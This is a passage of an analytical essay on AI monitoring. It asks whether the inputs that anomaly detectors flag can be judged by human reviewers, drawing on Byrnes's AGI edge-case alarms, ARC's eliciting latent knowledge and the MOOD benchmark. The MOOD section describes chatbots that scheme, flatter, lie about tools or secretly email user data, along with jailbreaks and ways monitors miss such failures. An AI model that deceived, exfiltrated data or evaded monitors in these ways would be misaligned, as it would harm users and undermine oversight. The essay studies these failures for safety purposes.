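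So the reply succeeds against a simple reading of Lang and Baum's experiment, in which anything an algorithm finds informative must baffle people. It's less reassuring when a detector has to examine plans, designs or computer code produced by an AI system. The system invents these rather than drawing them from natural data, and there may be no author whose intention settles how to classify them. When such a system proposes an unfamiliar kind of machine, the reviewer could be more like Lang and Baum's labellers than like someone reading messy handwriting.

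### Alarms about thoughts

Byrnes considers this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The hypothetical AGI he works on learns roughly the way a brain does. It would have a large model of the world, learned from experience, and a set of smaller models trained on human labels to score each of its thoughts. One score might predict whether a plan involves deceiving anyone, and another whether it would lead to human flourishing. An edge case is a thought for which these scores no longer mean what their designers intended. Byrnes last revised his views on the subject in January 2026 and describes them as very lightly held.

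He is cautiously optimistic that a fairly simple program could detect edge cases. The scores might become very uncertain or start to conflict in new ways. The AGI's estimate of a plan's value might swing between positive and negative as it attends to different parts of the plan. Or its model of the world might settle on a state it previously treated as very improbable. A program could check for all of these without understanding what the thought was about.

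Finding out what the thought was about is much harder. Byrnes imagines a monitor that stops the AGI at an edge case and prints out its activations, so that programmers can work out what it was thinking and tell it how good or bad the thought was. But programmers can't simply be shown an AGI's thought, as they could be shown an odd picture given to an image classifier. *Textual Membership Queries* (2018) describes a milder form of this problem in active learning, where algorithms usually work with numerical features and people can only label the text or image itself. Its solution is to generate a readable text for people to label. For an AGI, somebody would first have to find a way to translate the thought faithfully.

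Byrnes also expects edge cases to come up so often that programmers would lack the time and staff to deal with them, which is a separate problem. Suppose there are 10,000 alarms a day and each takes five minutes to review. That is 833 hours of work, or about 104 people on eight-hour shifts. The company can hire more reviewers or accept a slower system, but this only helps if the reviewers can understand each case. Otherwise, even one alarm is a problem that more reviewers can't solve. Waymo's backlog in San Francisco was a problem of numbers, whereas more time would not have helped a labeller judge Lang and Baum's blurs.

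The two-region argument predicts the inscrutable thoughts but not the growing number of alarms. In the table, flags fall from 400 to 150 as the system becomes familiar with more of the world. Byrnes can expect them to rise because he means a different kind of familiarity. The AGI's model of the world can grow without human help, but the scores depend on human labels. As the AGI learns to think about more things, more of its thoughts will fall outside the cases people have labelled, even if the AGI itself is familiar with them.

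Byrnes doesn't know of a good way to handle the alarms. The AGI could treat every edge case as a bad idea and avoid it, but then it might do nothing useful, and he expects programmers would make it less cautious until it did. Or the AGI could want to ask for clarification and use all its intelligence to explain the case, as a person would. Byrnes finds this appealing, but points out that the desire to ask is also learned and has its own edge cases. For example, it might be unclear what the AGI should do if its supervisor is drunk, or whether it may ask a leading question.

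For values, even a good explanation may not be enough. Byrnes imagines someone who has never heard of an em (a human mind copied onto a computer) and must suddenly decide whether to care about its welfare. He says he would look for analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and notice how he reacted to different ways of thinking about it. That is a sensible way to form an opinion, but it's hard to call it reporting a label that already existed.

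### When the world-models differ

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, has a more formal account of how an AI's knowledge might fail to reach the people who question it. The center assumes that a person and an AI have the same observations, such as a video, but explain them with different models of the world. The AI's model may include bacteria, for instance, while the person's includes only the fact that people become sick.

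Let $s$ be a possible history of the world as the person would describe it, and $O(s)$ what the person would see if that history were true. Given an observation $\omega$, an idealised person works out which histories are likely, using prior beliefs $P$, and answers a question $q$ accordingly:

$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s \mid O(s)=\omega)\big).$$

The AI has its own histories $s'$, prior $P'$ and observation function $O'$. To be useful, it should first work out what happened in its own terms and then use a translation $c$ to put the result into the person's terms:

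$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q,\omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; c(P'(s' \mid O'(s')=\omega))\big).$$

The two answers normally agree, but they differ when the observations are misleading. Suppose someone has hacked a camera so that it shows a cat in an empty room. The AI may know about the hack, so a correct translation of what it knows would be that there is no cat. A person who sees only the video would conclude that there is one. Christiano worries that training on human answers would teach an AI to predict the person's conclusion, because that may be simpler than learning the translation.

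If a detector flagged the video because the AI's internal state was unusual, a reviewer would see an ordinary cat and dismiss the alarm. The reviewer would have no reason to say "I don't know", as they might with a blur between two digits. Flagged inputs can therefore lie outside $H$ and still look ordinary.

Even a correct translation would leave out whatever the person has no concept for. Christiano's example is an AI that builds tiny machines. The translation might show humans in control of events, although the machines could easily overpower them. He at first expected this to be a severe problem but came to think it was probably manageable. He argues that events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences people do understand. For example, if the machines subtly changed how human brains worked, people might not understand the mechanism but could still learn that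 the changes systematically pushed their decisions in one direction.

This is a serious objection to the idea that $H$ has a fixed edge. A reviewer who can't say what a flagged design is might still be able to judge, from an honest account of its effects, that nobody should build it. But Christiano's optimism assumes that people have truthful help from an AI about as capable as the system in question. He considered the problem of misleading observations unsolved, and the Alignment Research Center later treated it as part of a larger problem that it calls eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI to report what it knows.

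### Whether the familiar region will cover the human one

In August 2026 Armstrong argued that people still have an ability that language models lack, which he calls strong generalisation. He means the mix of skills that lets a person keep working towards a goal in a new situation without losing track of what is going on. If he is right, $F$ doesn't yet cover $H$. Many situations that are unfamiliar to an AI system would be easy for people, and those are the cases where it's useful to ask them.

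Armstrong divides the process into three steps: a person notices that something about a situation doesn't fit, works out which missing features matter, and weighs the relevant concepts to reach a verdict. He thinks language models are good at the last step but poor at the first two. He tested this with a disguised version of the story in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, someone grabs one of his "fellows" by the neck and argues that this small, pale and rather stupid individual isn't human. Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, replied that the individual was human. It recognised the similarity to the story and suggested using a plucked bird instead, but never considered that the "fellow" might be a plucked bird.

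One prompt can't establish much about language models in general. Armstrong admits that his wording was misleading, since a "fellow" is usually a person, though he says that was the point. A reader objected that Diogenes's audience could see the chicken, while the model had only a few words of text. A fairer comparison would be with people who read the same text, some of whom would probably miss the chicken too.

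Language models do well on nearly every benchmark, including those made of long tasks, but Armstrong says they can't reproduce that performance in the real world, and he takes this gap as evidence for his view. He thinks engineers can usually modify a system to solve a problem once somebody has turned it into a test, but that the success doesn't carry over to the next unfamiliar problem. He points to self-driving cars, which he says still need human oversight because they can't deal consistently with new situations. Waymo's taxis give his view some support, since they sometimes asked for confirmation at dark traffic signals that a person could presumably judge at a glance. Armstrong accepts, however, that both sides can find strong confirmation in the same history, which can be read as steady improvement or as a series of repairs that never fix the underlying problem.

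If Armstrong is right about noticing, the claim that flags reliably mark what lies outside $F$ is also doubtful. Claude did not express doubt about the chicken and then ask someone. A system that does not notice that a situation is unusual may not flag it, so a person who could have judged it immediately never gets the chance. The danger would then come more from inputs that go unflagged than from flagged inputs that people cannot judge.

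Armstrong's case for human judgement is also stronger for the present than for the future. He expects that aligned AI systems will eventually have to make decisions in situations no human has ever encountered, and wants them to generalise human values for themselves. A system can test its predictions about facts. Settles describes a "robot scientist" that invented its own experiments on yeast and learned from whether the yeast grew, at about a hundredth of the material cost of choosing experiments at random. It could try strange experiments because it learned from the results rather than from human judgement. Armstrong points out that no such test exists for values, so experiments can't replace human judgement where it fails.

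### How relabelling could use up the easy flags

$F$ could cover $H$ even if AI systems do not generalise better than people. Each time developers add harmless anomalies to the training data, as Feng and colleagues suggest, similar inputs become familiar. But reviewers can clear only the inputs they can judge. If they answer "I don't know" to the rest, those inputs remain unfamiliar and the detector keeps flagging them.

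Suppose a detector flags 300 kinds of input that people can judge and 300 kinds that they can't, all equally common. In each round of relabelling, reviewers settle half of the remaining judgeable kinds. After one round, 150 judgeable kinds remain, and the unjudgeable share of flags has risen from 50% to 67%. After three rounds it is about 89%. The share rises even though the reviewers make no mistakes, because they settle only the kinds they can judge.

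The result changes if new kinds of input that people can judge keep appearing. If 100 of these appear after every round, and no new unjudgeable ones do, the number of judgeable kinds falls only to about 200 and the unjudgeable share levels off at about 60%. If more than 100 appear after each round, the share levels off lower.

The result also changes if reviewers guess. If they guess at half of the unjudgeable kinds of input in each round, and developers add those answers to the training data too, both groups of flags shrink at the same rate and the unjudgeable share stays at 50%. The flags would look less troublesome than under honest reviewing, but the system would have learned the guesses as facts.

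## The case that most flagged inputs are ordinary and easy to judge

An input can be unfamiliar to an AI system for ordinary reasons. The system's developers may have collected no examples in some language, or a tool may have returned an error for the first time. People deal with foreign languages and error messages every day, so if most flags come from gaps like these, reviewers can judge most of the flagged inputs. Much of $H$, the inputs people can judge, would then remain outside $F$, the inputs familiar to the system.

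### Seven failures left out of training

Some of the most direct evidence about what detectors flag comes from MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), the benchmark behind the to-do list example. Developers train guard models on vast collections of known failures, so it is hard to find a failure that is missing from their training data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a narrow set of 85,164 conversations. To build the set, they took questions from an existing collection, prompted a language model to answer with a chosen level of harmful intent, and used another model's scores to sort the conversations into safe and unsafe. They kept seven kinds of failure out of the set and tested the monitors on those.

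Some of the failures begin with an unusual prompt. These include jailbreaks (requests disguised to get past a chatbot's safety training), two kinds of deception about tools, and a set of insecure code. The rest pair ordinary prompts with unusual replies, in which the chatbot schemes, flatters the user excessively or tries to control them. To check whether the failures had leaked into the training data, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of the data for each one. It usually reported matches in under 1% of conversations, and most of those matches were wrong.

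Each monitor adds a detector's anomaly score to the guard model's danger score:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

Feng and colleagues made the weight $\lambda$ as large as they could without lowering performance on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. They did not tune it on the seven failures, because those were supposed to be unforeseen. The threshold again allows false alarms on 1% of familiar, safe conversations. The table shows recall, the percentage of bad conversations that a monitor flags, for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The last column adds both perplexity and Mahalanobis distance. The bottom row gives Feng and colleagues' overall average, which also includes familiar kinds of unsafe conversation.

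| Failure | What a reviewer has to notice | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | A disguised request, sometimes in code | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | A reply that contradicts the tool's output | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | An action the user never requested | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | A security hole | 0.0% | 0.6% |
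| Scheming | A harmful plan in the chatbot's notes | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | Praise in place of a truthful answer | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling replies | Advice that harms the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven failures | | 31.3% | 39.2% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | A harmful answer | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight sets | | 38.8% | 45.7% |

A small guard model with both detectors did slightly better than a much larger one without them. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors averaged 36.7% over all eight sets, compared with 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone.

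Given the sizes of the test sets, the table implies that the detectors raised the number of flagged bad conversations by about 610. Nearly all of the increase came from jailbreaks, scheming, flattery and controlling replies. A reviewer may need to decode some of the jailbreaks, but should be able to judge most of the others by reading them. In one scheming conversation, for example, the chatbot writes out a plan to harm the user before it replies. Some of the more specific labels are debatable. When a language model checked a sample of the controlling replies, it rejected about 7%, including advice on the meanest way to end a relationship. People might disagree about whether that reply is controlling, but a reviewer only has to decide whether it's bad.

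The results for tools and code are much worse, with no method in the benchmark reaching 20% on any of those three sets. In one conversation, a user asks whether 17 is a prime number, and the chatbot emails the user's profile and conversation history to someone before answering. Anyone who saw the tool calls would know immediately that something was wrong. Insecure code is harder to judge. One example puts a value from a web address straight into a database command, which a programmer would probably recognise as dangerous and most other people would not.

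These detectors show no sign of flagging conversations that people can't judge more often than others. A careful reader could assess most of what they flagged, and the detectors missed some very easy cases as well as some that need an expert. This supports the claim that most flagged inputs are easy to judge, but not the claim that reviewers will see most of the easy cases.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

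A detector that measures unfamiliarity will also flag harmless conversations that are unfamiliar. To find out how often this happens, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, including one in which a user asks for a knock-knock joke. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance added. They then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector. The flag rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, while average recall over the eight sets of bad conversations stayed at 44.8%.

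The Swahili conversations illustrate the optimistic view well. Almost all of them raised a flag, none was dangerous, and a developer needed only 20 examples to remove most of the flags.

It may seem surprising that 20 examples could do so much, but the formula for Mahalanobis distance suggests why. Suppose that familiar conversations vary along some direction in activation space with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that Swahili conversations lie 10 units from the centre. That direction alone adds $(10/0.1)^2 = 10{,}000$ to their squared distance. If the developer adds 20 of them to 50,000 familiar conversations, the variance in that direction rises from 0.01 to about

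$$0.01 + \frac{20}{50{,}000}\times 10^2 = 0.05,$$

and the contribution falls to about $100/0.05 = 2{,}000$. Apart from the 20 examples, these numbers are invented. In general, if $m$ examples of a new kind join $N$ familiar ones, their shared displacement can add no more than about $N/m$ to the squared distance, however far away they started.

However, a reviewer who reads no Swahili and has no help could not judge any of the roughly 490 flagged conversations. A Swahili speaker could judge nearly all of them easily, and the first reviewer might be able to do the same with a translation program. The share of unjudgeable flags could therefore fall from almost 100% to almost zero without any change to the detector or the conversations.

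Feng and colleagues could be confident that the Swahili conversations were harmless because they had made them from safe ones. A developer whose chatbot suddenly becomes popular in Kenya has no such originals, so somebody has to read the conversations before they go into the training data. The benchmark's only Swahili set is harmless, so it can't measure how well the adjusted monitor would catch harmful conversations in Swahili.

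### What people recognise in altered pictures

MOOD has no human reviewers to compare with its monitors, but researchers have given people and image models the same unfamiliar pictures. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested five people on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and on the newer ImageNetV2 in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Some of the same researchers had built ImageNetV2 by closely following the original procedure. The two collections differ only subtly, but every model scored between 5 and 8 percentage points lower on the new photographs. ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 84.2% to 75.7%. No person's accuracy changed by as much as one point. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the best person scored above 99% on both collections, while the best model scored 95% on the old one and 89% on the new one.

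The optimistic view predicts this pattern, since the change worsened the models' performance but did not affect people's. However, the five people were authors of the paper and had trained for about two months. They wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience about the hardest breeds. Few companies will prepare their reviewers so thoroughly.

Test sets like this can also exclude the photographs that people would find hardest. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) considered only shifts for which people had thoroughly reviewed the test pictures and kept those with correct labels. That makes sense for testing models, since a wrong label can make a correct answer count as an error. But reviewers are unlikely to keep a photograph if they can't tell what it shows, so high human accuracy on the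 remaining photographs partly results from how researchers chose them.

People do fail when pictures are altered more strongly. For *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with noise, blur or low contrast. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and people chose among 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The best models did better than people on most of the sets. Geirhos and colleagues excluded conditions in which people averaged below 20%, such as photographs at 3% contrast, from their overall scores because there is little point in comparing a model's mistakes with random guesses.

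Reducing a picture of a dog to 3% contrast doesn't change the rule for labelling it, so this is covariate shift. People still couldn't judge such pictures in the time they had. Geirhos and colleagues showed the pictures only briefly to make the comparison with the models fair, and a reviewer could look for longer. But an input can keep its correct label and still be hard to judge.

Older tests used blur and noise, which were new to image models trained on curated photographs but are familiar to models trained on the web. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions that are unlikely to appear online. One replaces each tile of a picture with a different photograph of a similar colour. The 19 people tested had two and a half seconds to look at each picture and another two to answer. They averaged 47.0%, and the best of them scored 55.2%, while the best model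 reached 67.5%.

People may fail at these distorted pictures even though enough information remains for a correct answer. One distortion redraws a picture as short, bent vertical lines. Li and colleagues trained a model on examples of their distortions, and its accuracy on the line pictures rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, while the best person scored 55.3%. People might also have improved with practice, but the experimenters deliberately used different distortions in the warm-up.

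These results are awkward for the optimistic view. In 2020, even an ordinary new set of photographs was hard for models, though not for people. By 2025, researchers who wanted pictures unlike those in web-trained models' training data were using strange distortions that people also found hard. The two-region argument would predict this change if easy novelties become familiar first. But Li and colleagues wanted a range of difficulty, and they adjusted the strongest level of each distortion until either people or a comparison model did no better than chance. The 47.0% average partly reflects that choice, so it isn't an estimate of how often people can recognise inputs that are unfamiliar to a modern model.

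### Unusual cases from systems in use

Benchmark builders choose how difficult their inputs are, but a system in use has to handle whatever arrives. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search for unforeseen failures in ChatGPT. AI models searched past conversations for places where the user's mood had worsened and assessed whether ChatGPT was responsible. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to violate OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. This method responds to users' reactions rather than to novelty, so it is not an anomaly detector in the strict sense, but it serves a similar purpose.

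Most of the failures in Sheahan's examples are mundane. A user asked where a strong earthquake they had just felt was centred, and ChatGPT described a different earthquake and stood by its answer. In another conversation, it promised to do work in the background and later admitted that it couldn't. It also wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, when the user may have meant only certain cells. A reviewer who reads these conversations to the end can easily see what went wrong, partly because the users complain. The macro would have been harder to judge before anyone ran it, since the request was ambiguous. Even ordinary failures may therefore be much easier to judge when they are flagged after the damage is done.

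Sheahan presents these as representative examples, not a random sample. The AI models also reported some problems that users apparently couldn't see, and a reviewer with only the conversation might have missed them too. In at least one case, the user's intent mattered. ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, and whether it had misbehaved depended partly on whether the user had revealed a plan to cheat that person.

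The other deployed systems fit the optimistic view fairly well. Only a few per cent of the Hubble anomalies fitted no existing scheme, though the astronomers' training examples may have favoured kinds they already knew. Waymo's backlog in San Francisco shows that one ordinary event can fill a queue with nearly identical requests. Most cases may be easy if reviewers count every request, but the proportion could be quite different if they count each kind of problem once.

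Axelsson's arithmetic gives a reason to expect most computer security alarms to be harmless, because intrusions are so rare. But a harmless alarm can still be hard to judge. An operator may need an hour to establish that a strange login came from an employee on holiday, and an operator who has only a minute can't judge the alarm.

### Concepts that people lack but could learn

In all of these cases, somebody already has the concept needed to judge the input. Wentworth considers the harder case of an AI system with useful concepts that no person has yet. He compares people to someone who grew up in a desert tribe with little outside contact, who may have no concept of snow but can understand it after encountering it. Wentworth expects people to be able to learn an AI's new concepts in the same way, because he thinks these concepts will be natural abstractions. These are ways of summarising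 the world that many different minds would find useful, whether or not they have discovered them yet.

Wentworth argues that if people could recognise and understand a concept, modelling how they would reason about it or value it should be conceptually straightforward. Byrnes doubts this for cases such as the em, where a person has to form an opinion rather than report one. Wentworth replies that the AI doesn't need human feelings to handle an em correctly if it can model human reasoning well enough to work out how people would value one.

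Their disagreement depends on whether human values can be separated from the rest of human thought. Wentworth weakly expects that they can, which would let an AI consult a model of human values and do its other reasoning in its own way. Byrnes thinks that deciding whether to care about ems uses the same mental activities as making sense of any confusing topic. If so, the part of the AI that predicts the human verdict would have to do most of what a human mind does, and building it would be about as hard as building a safe AI.

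Shankar and colleagues provide modest evidence that people can learn unfamiliar categories well enough to judge them. Their five labellers trained on distinctions that few people know, including those among 118 dog breeds, and then scored between 91.9% and 97.3% on the original photographs. But the labellers could look up the breeds and ask an expert who already knew them. If only the AI system has a concept, people may have to learn it from that system's explanations.

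Understanding a concept also doesn't guarantee good judgement, as one of Wentworth's own examples suggests. Someone who is sure of their values wants a design for a cheap fusion generator, but never thinks to ask whether it could also be used to make bombs. A reviewer might understand every part of the machine and approve it because they didn't think to ask either. Wentworth concludes that if a system can design machines far outside what people know how to reason about, checking that those machines do what people intend takes equally superhuman reasoning. His argument is therefore a good reply to the claim that people could never understand the flagged inputs, but a weaker reply to the claim that they would judge them badly.

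### When the answer changes and the input doesn't

Li and colleagues designed their distortions as a covariate shift. The Swahili conversations are also a covariate shift, because translating a safe reply doesn't make it unsafe. Much of the experimental evidence that flagged inputs are easy to judge therefore comes from changes designed not to affect the right answer. None of these experiments measures how common such changes are elsewhere.

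Flagged inputs that are easy to judge may be less common in tables of records than in pictures. A photograph usually contains what a person needs to name the main object in it, but a row in a bank's table leaves out much of what determines whether a borrower will repay. Suppose a large local employer closes. Applicants with the same income, savings and credit history as last year's borrowers may now be much more likely to default. This is concept shift, and a loan officer will see nothing odd in any one of the applications. The correct label becomes clear only when the borrower repays or defaults.

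If concept shift is more common than covariate shift, people's skill with altered pictures is weak evidence of how well they would judge most of the changes a system will meet. But that wouldn't make most flags hard to judge, because an application that looks just like last year's gives no sign of concept shift to a detector that examines only the inputs. Suppose that 300 affected inputs look different but keep their old labels, while 700 look ordinary but need new ones. If the detector flags 60% of the first group and 1% of the second, it raises 180 flags for covariate shift and 7 for concept shift. Covariate shift would account for 30% of the affected inputs and 96% of the flags.

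Those reviewers could truthfully report that most of their flags were ordinary, while the system made most of its mistakes on inputs they never saw. A developer could use labels to test for concept shift, as Oda did, but the alarm would then cover a whole batch of loans, and the officer still couldn't tell which new applicants will default. Other concept shifts are easy for the right person to judge, since a shopper who no longer wants a newsletter, for example, can say so immediately.

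### What relabelling leaves behind

The Swahili result also gives an estimate of how relabelling changes the mix of flags. Suppose a system receives 2,000 harmless inputs that reviewers can read and that are as easy to learn as the Swahili conversations. The detector also flags 10 inputs that nobody can judge. At the measured rates, the number of easy flags falls from 1,968 to 152 after the developer adds 20 examples. The unjudgeable share of flags then rises from 0.5% to 6.2%, although there are still 10 of them.

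Familiar, safe conversations also trigger some false alarms. If the detector flags 1% of 100,000 such conversations, that adds 1,000 easy flags that relabelling doesn't remove. The table's last column includes them. The bottom row shows the case where further relabelling brings the flag rate for the new inputs down to the same 1%.

| Stage | Easy flags on new inputs | Unjudgeable flags | Unjudgeable share of flags on new inputs | Share including false alarms |
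|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before relabelling | 1,968 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| After 20 examples | 152 | 10 | 6.2% | 0.9% |
| After further relabelling | 20 | 10 | 33% | 1.0% |

Someone who expects most flags to become unjudgeable can point out that the unjudgeable share of flags on new inputs rose twelvefold without the detector getting worse. Reviewers who did well in the first month would face a harder mix in the second, so their early accuracy would be a poor predictor of their later accuracy. An optimist can reply that about 94% of the flags on new inputs are still easy to judge after the 20 examples, and that the unjudgeable share rose only because reviewers no longer have to read the same harmless thing almost 2,000 times.

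The optimist can add that relabelling saves time. At 30 seconds each, the original 1,978 flags would take about 16 and a half hours to review. If reviewers spent the same total time on the remaining 162, they would have about six minutes for each. Whether reviewers can judge an input depends partly on how long they have, so some of the 10 might become judgeable. The extra time could help with a long piece of code, though not with a blur that has no correct label.

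The calculation assumes that other harmless inputs would respond to relabelling the way the Swahili conversations did, that no new kinds of harmless input arrive in the meantime, and that reviewers make no mistakes on the easy ones. It also assumes that the same 10 inputs remain flagged. This is doubtful, because the examples that bring Swahili conversations closer to the familiar data will also bring closer anything else that lies in the same direction. Some of the 10 might then fall below the threshold without anyone having judged them, and the developer could mistake their smaller share of the flags for progress.

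Relabelling can also help the guard model catch failures it used to miss. When Feng and colleagues added the conversations with hidden tool use to its training data, its recall on deception about missing or failed tools rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. Adding jailbreaks raised recall on hidden tool use from 2.8% to 20.8%. But training on all six of the other failures raised recall on insecure code only from zero to 1.9%. A programmer could have judged many of the insecure code conversations, but the monitor would have to flag them first.

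## Whether detectors pick out what people find hard

Both sides can accept that detectors flag what is unfamiliar to an AI system, but they disagree about whether people also find those inputs hard. Selection will be adverse if people usually do, and advantageous if AI systems mostly struggle with things people find easy.

### Questions that models could not learn to answer

Lang and Baum's algorithm generated the blurs that confused people, but Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found a related problem with real photographs. They tested eight active learning methods with five models on visual question answering, in which a model receives a photograph and a question about it. They used four collections of questions, the largest with a pool of 900,000. In each round, a method selected another 10% of the pool, and the researchers retrained the model using the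 collection's existing answers as labels. The methods did little or no better than choosing questions at random, and sometimes did worse.

To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and recorded how much probability it gave to the correct answer each time it saw a question. For 25–30% of the questions, this probability stayed low throughout training. Wrong labels were too rare to explain them all. The active learning methods selected many of these unlearnable questions early on, and chose mainly easier ones only when the unlearnable ones ran low.

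The researchers then examined a random sample of 100 unlearnable questions from both VQA-2, whose questions people wrote, and GQA, whose questions are synthetic. The sampled questions from each collection all fell into two groups, which differed between the collections. The researchers did not test how well people could answer these questions, but the examples give a fair idea of how well they would do.

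| Collection | Group | Example | Could a person answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-2 | Reading text | The first word on a black car | Yes, if the text is legible |
| VQA-2 | Outside knowledge | The meaning of a symbol on a blanket | Yes, if they know the symbol or can look it up |
| GQA | Underspecified questions | What is on a shelf that holds several things | They could list the objects, but not tell which one counts as correct |
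| GQA | Several steps of reasoning | The vehicle on the road that has a box beside it | Usually, after rereading the question |

In three of the four groups, the models failed for reasons that wouldn't make the task hard for most people. In the fourth, no single answer is correct, but a reviewer could see this immediately and say so.

These questions also complicate the argument that relabelling uses up the easy flags, which depends on similar inputs becoming familiar to the system once a person answers one. The models in this experiment had the correct answers and still couldn't learn from them. Questions like these would keep coming back to reviewers, who would answer them correctly each time. The unjudgeable share of flags would stay low, but much of the reviewers' work wouldn't improve the system. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half the pool, mostly unlearnable questions, active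 learning became two to three times as efficient as random selection.

However, the models date from 2019 or earlier, and newer ones read text in photographs much better. This progress should shrink the groups that people find easy, but training cannot reveal which object on a full shelf an ambiguous question refers to. If the underspecified questions are the last to remain, the flags will have shifted towards inputs with no definite answer, much as the two-region argument predicts.

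### Pictures that belong to no known class

Active learning also works less well when the pool contains items unrelated to the task. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Coding for Active Learning under Class Distribution Mismatch*, imagine someone who searches the internet for pictures of dogs and cats and also collects deer, flowers and ships. They call it an invalid query when the algorithm wastes a request by asking an annotator whether a ship is a dog or a cat.

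*Meta-Query-Net* (Park, Shin and colleagues, 2022) measured how often it happens. The task used four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and foreign pictures from the other six made up either 10% or 60% of the pool. Each method selected 500 pictures in each of ten rounds. The simplest method selected the pictures on which the classifier was least confident. The other three were designed to avoid foreign pictures. CCAL (Du and colleagues) selects pictures that resemble a known class but differ from the examples already labelled. SIMILAR also uses the foreign pictures that annotators have identified so far. MQ-Net, Park and colleagues' own method, trains a small network to balance how likely a picture is to belong to the task against how useful its label would be for training the classifier.

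The table gives the percentage of selected pictures that had no valid label.

| Method | 10% foreign, first round | 10% foreign, last round | 60% foreign, first round | 60% foreign, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | 12.5% | 24.8% | 62.6% | 83.7% |
| CCAL | 11.0% | 11.5% | 58.1% | 58.2% |
| SIMILAR | 8.6% | 9.8% | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| MQ-Net | 5.2% | 24.2% | 17.2% | 64.4% |

The lowest-confidence method became more selective as the classifier improved. By the last round, it favoured foreign pictures by a factor of about 3.0 in the first pool and 3.4 in the second, compared with their original shares. Selection was almost equally strong in both pools, but a quarter of the requests were invalid in one and five sixths in the other. Most of that gap comes from how common foreign pictures originally were in each pool, which is consistent with Axelsson's arithmetic.

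MQ-Net produced the most accurate classifiers in both pools, even though it accepted more and more invalid queries as training went on. With 10% foreign pictures, its final accuracy was 93.1%, compared with 90.6% for CCAL and 89.9% for SIMILAR. Park and colleagues explain that foreign pictures tend to score highly on the same measures that identify informative ones. A filter strict enough to remove the foreign pictures also removes many informative ones. A developer who tried to spare reviewers the flags they can't judge could face the same trade-off.

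A picture without a valid label can still be easy to judge. Anyone can see that a ship is neither a dog nor a cat. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (Bai, Du and colleagues, 2024) lets the annotator choose a known class or mark the input as belonging to none of them. With that option, almost every invalid query in Park and colleagues' experiment would have an easy correct answer. *Deep Active Learning with Contrastive Learning Under Realistic Data Pool Assumptions* (Kim, Kim and Hwang, 2023) distinguishes inputs irrelevant to a task from inputs too ambiguous for a single label, and only the ambiguous ones resemble the blurred digits. The 83.7% therefore measures how strongly a method can select unfamiliar inputs, not how many of them people would get wrong. Some foreign classes are much harder to name than a ship. Du and colleagues mention medical data with types of lesion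 missing from the labelled examples.

The system can also learn from an answer of "none of these". Stojnić, Laskar and Tolias (2023), in *Training Ensembles with Inliers and Outliers for Semi-supervised Active Learning*, trained classifiers on 25 breeds of dog plus an extra class made up of the foreign pictures that annotators had rejected. They found that, with a good selection method, a separate filter might not be necessary. This worked because the later foreign pictures came from the same pool as the earlier ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025; not the group behind LAION-C), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested an extra class on foreign inputs that were less like the training examples. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network recognised bottles and cans as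 foreign but had trouble with hamsters and mice. Rejecting one kind of foreign input may therefore do little to help the system recognise another.

The inputs furthest from the familiar data may not be the ones people find hardest. Bai and colleagues compare sending annotators the highest-scoring inputs with sending them those closest to the detector's threshold. They note that the highest-scoring inputs are more obviously foreign, while those near the threshold may be very ambiguous. For example, people sorting cats and dogs can easily reject an aeroplane but might hesitate over a wolf. If difficulty peaks at a moderate distance, a stricter threshold would leave reviewers with easier flags. The earlier calculation, which used Feng and colleagues' recall in place of the flag rate for unjudgeable inputs, gave the opposite result.

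### Where a model's uncertainty comes from

Some detectors use a classifier's uncertainty about the label, and evidence suggests that this uncertainty is related to how people judge the input. Li, Lu and colleagues used human annotations that record how many labels apply to each ImageNet photograph. They tested five models, ranging from a small network to a very large one pretrained on internet data. On average, the models were significantly more uncertain about photographs with several valid labels. These photographs belonged to the training distribution, and uncertainty separated them only weakly from photographs of new classes.

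A photograph with two labels need not be hard for a person, so this may not be adverse selection, although it looks like it. Someone who sees a dog next to a ball can name both. The photograph becomes a problem only when the reviewer has to choose a single answer, as with the question about the shelf.

A standard formula separates two sources of uncertainty. Let $p(y\mid x,\theta)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to label $y$ for input $x$. For a collection of models with different parameters,

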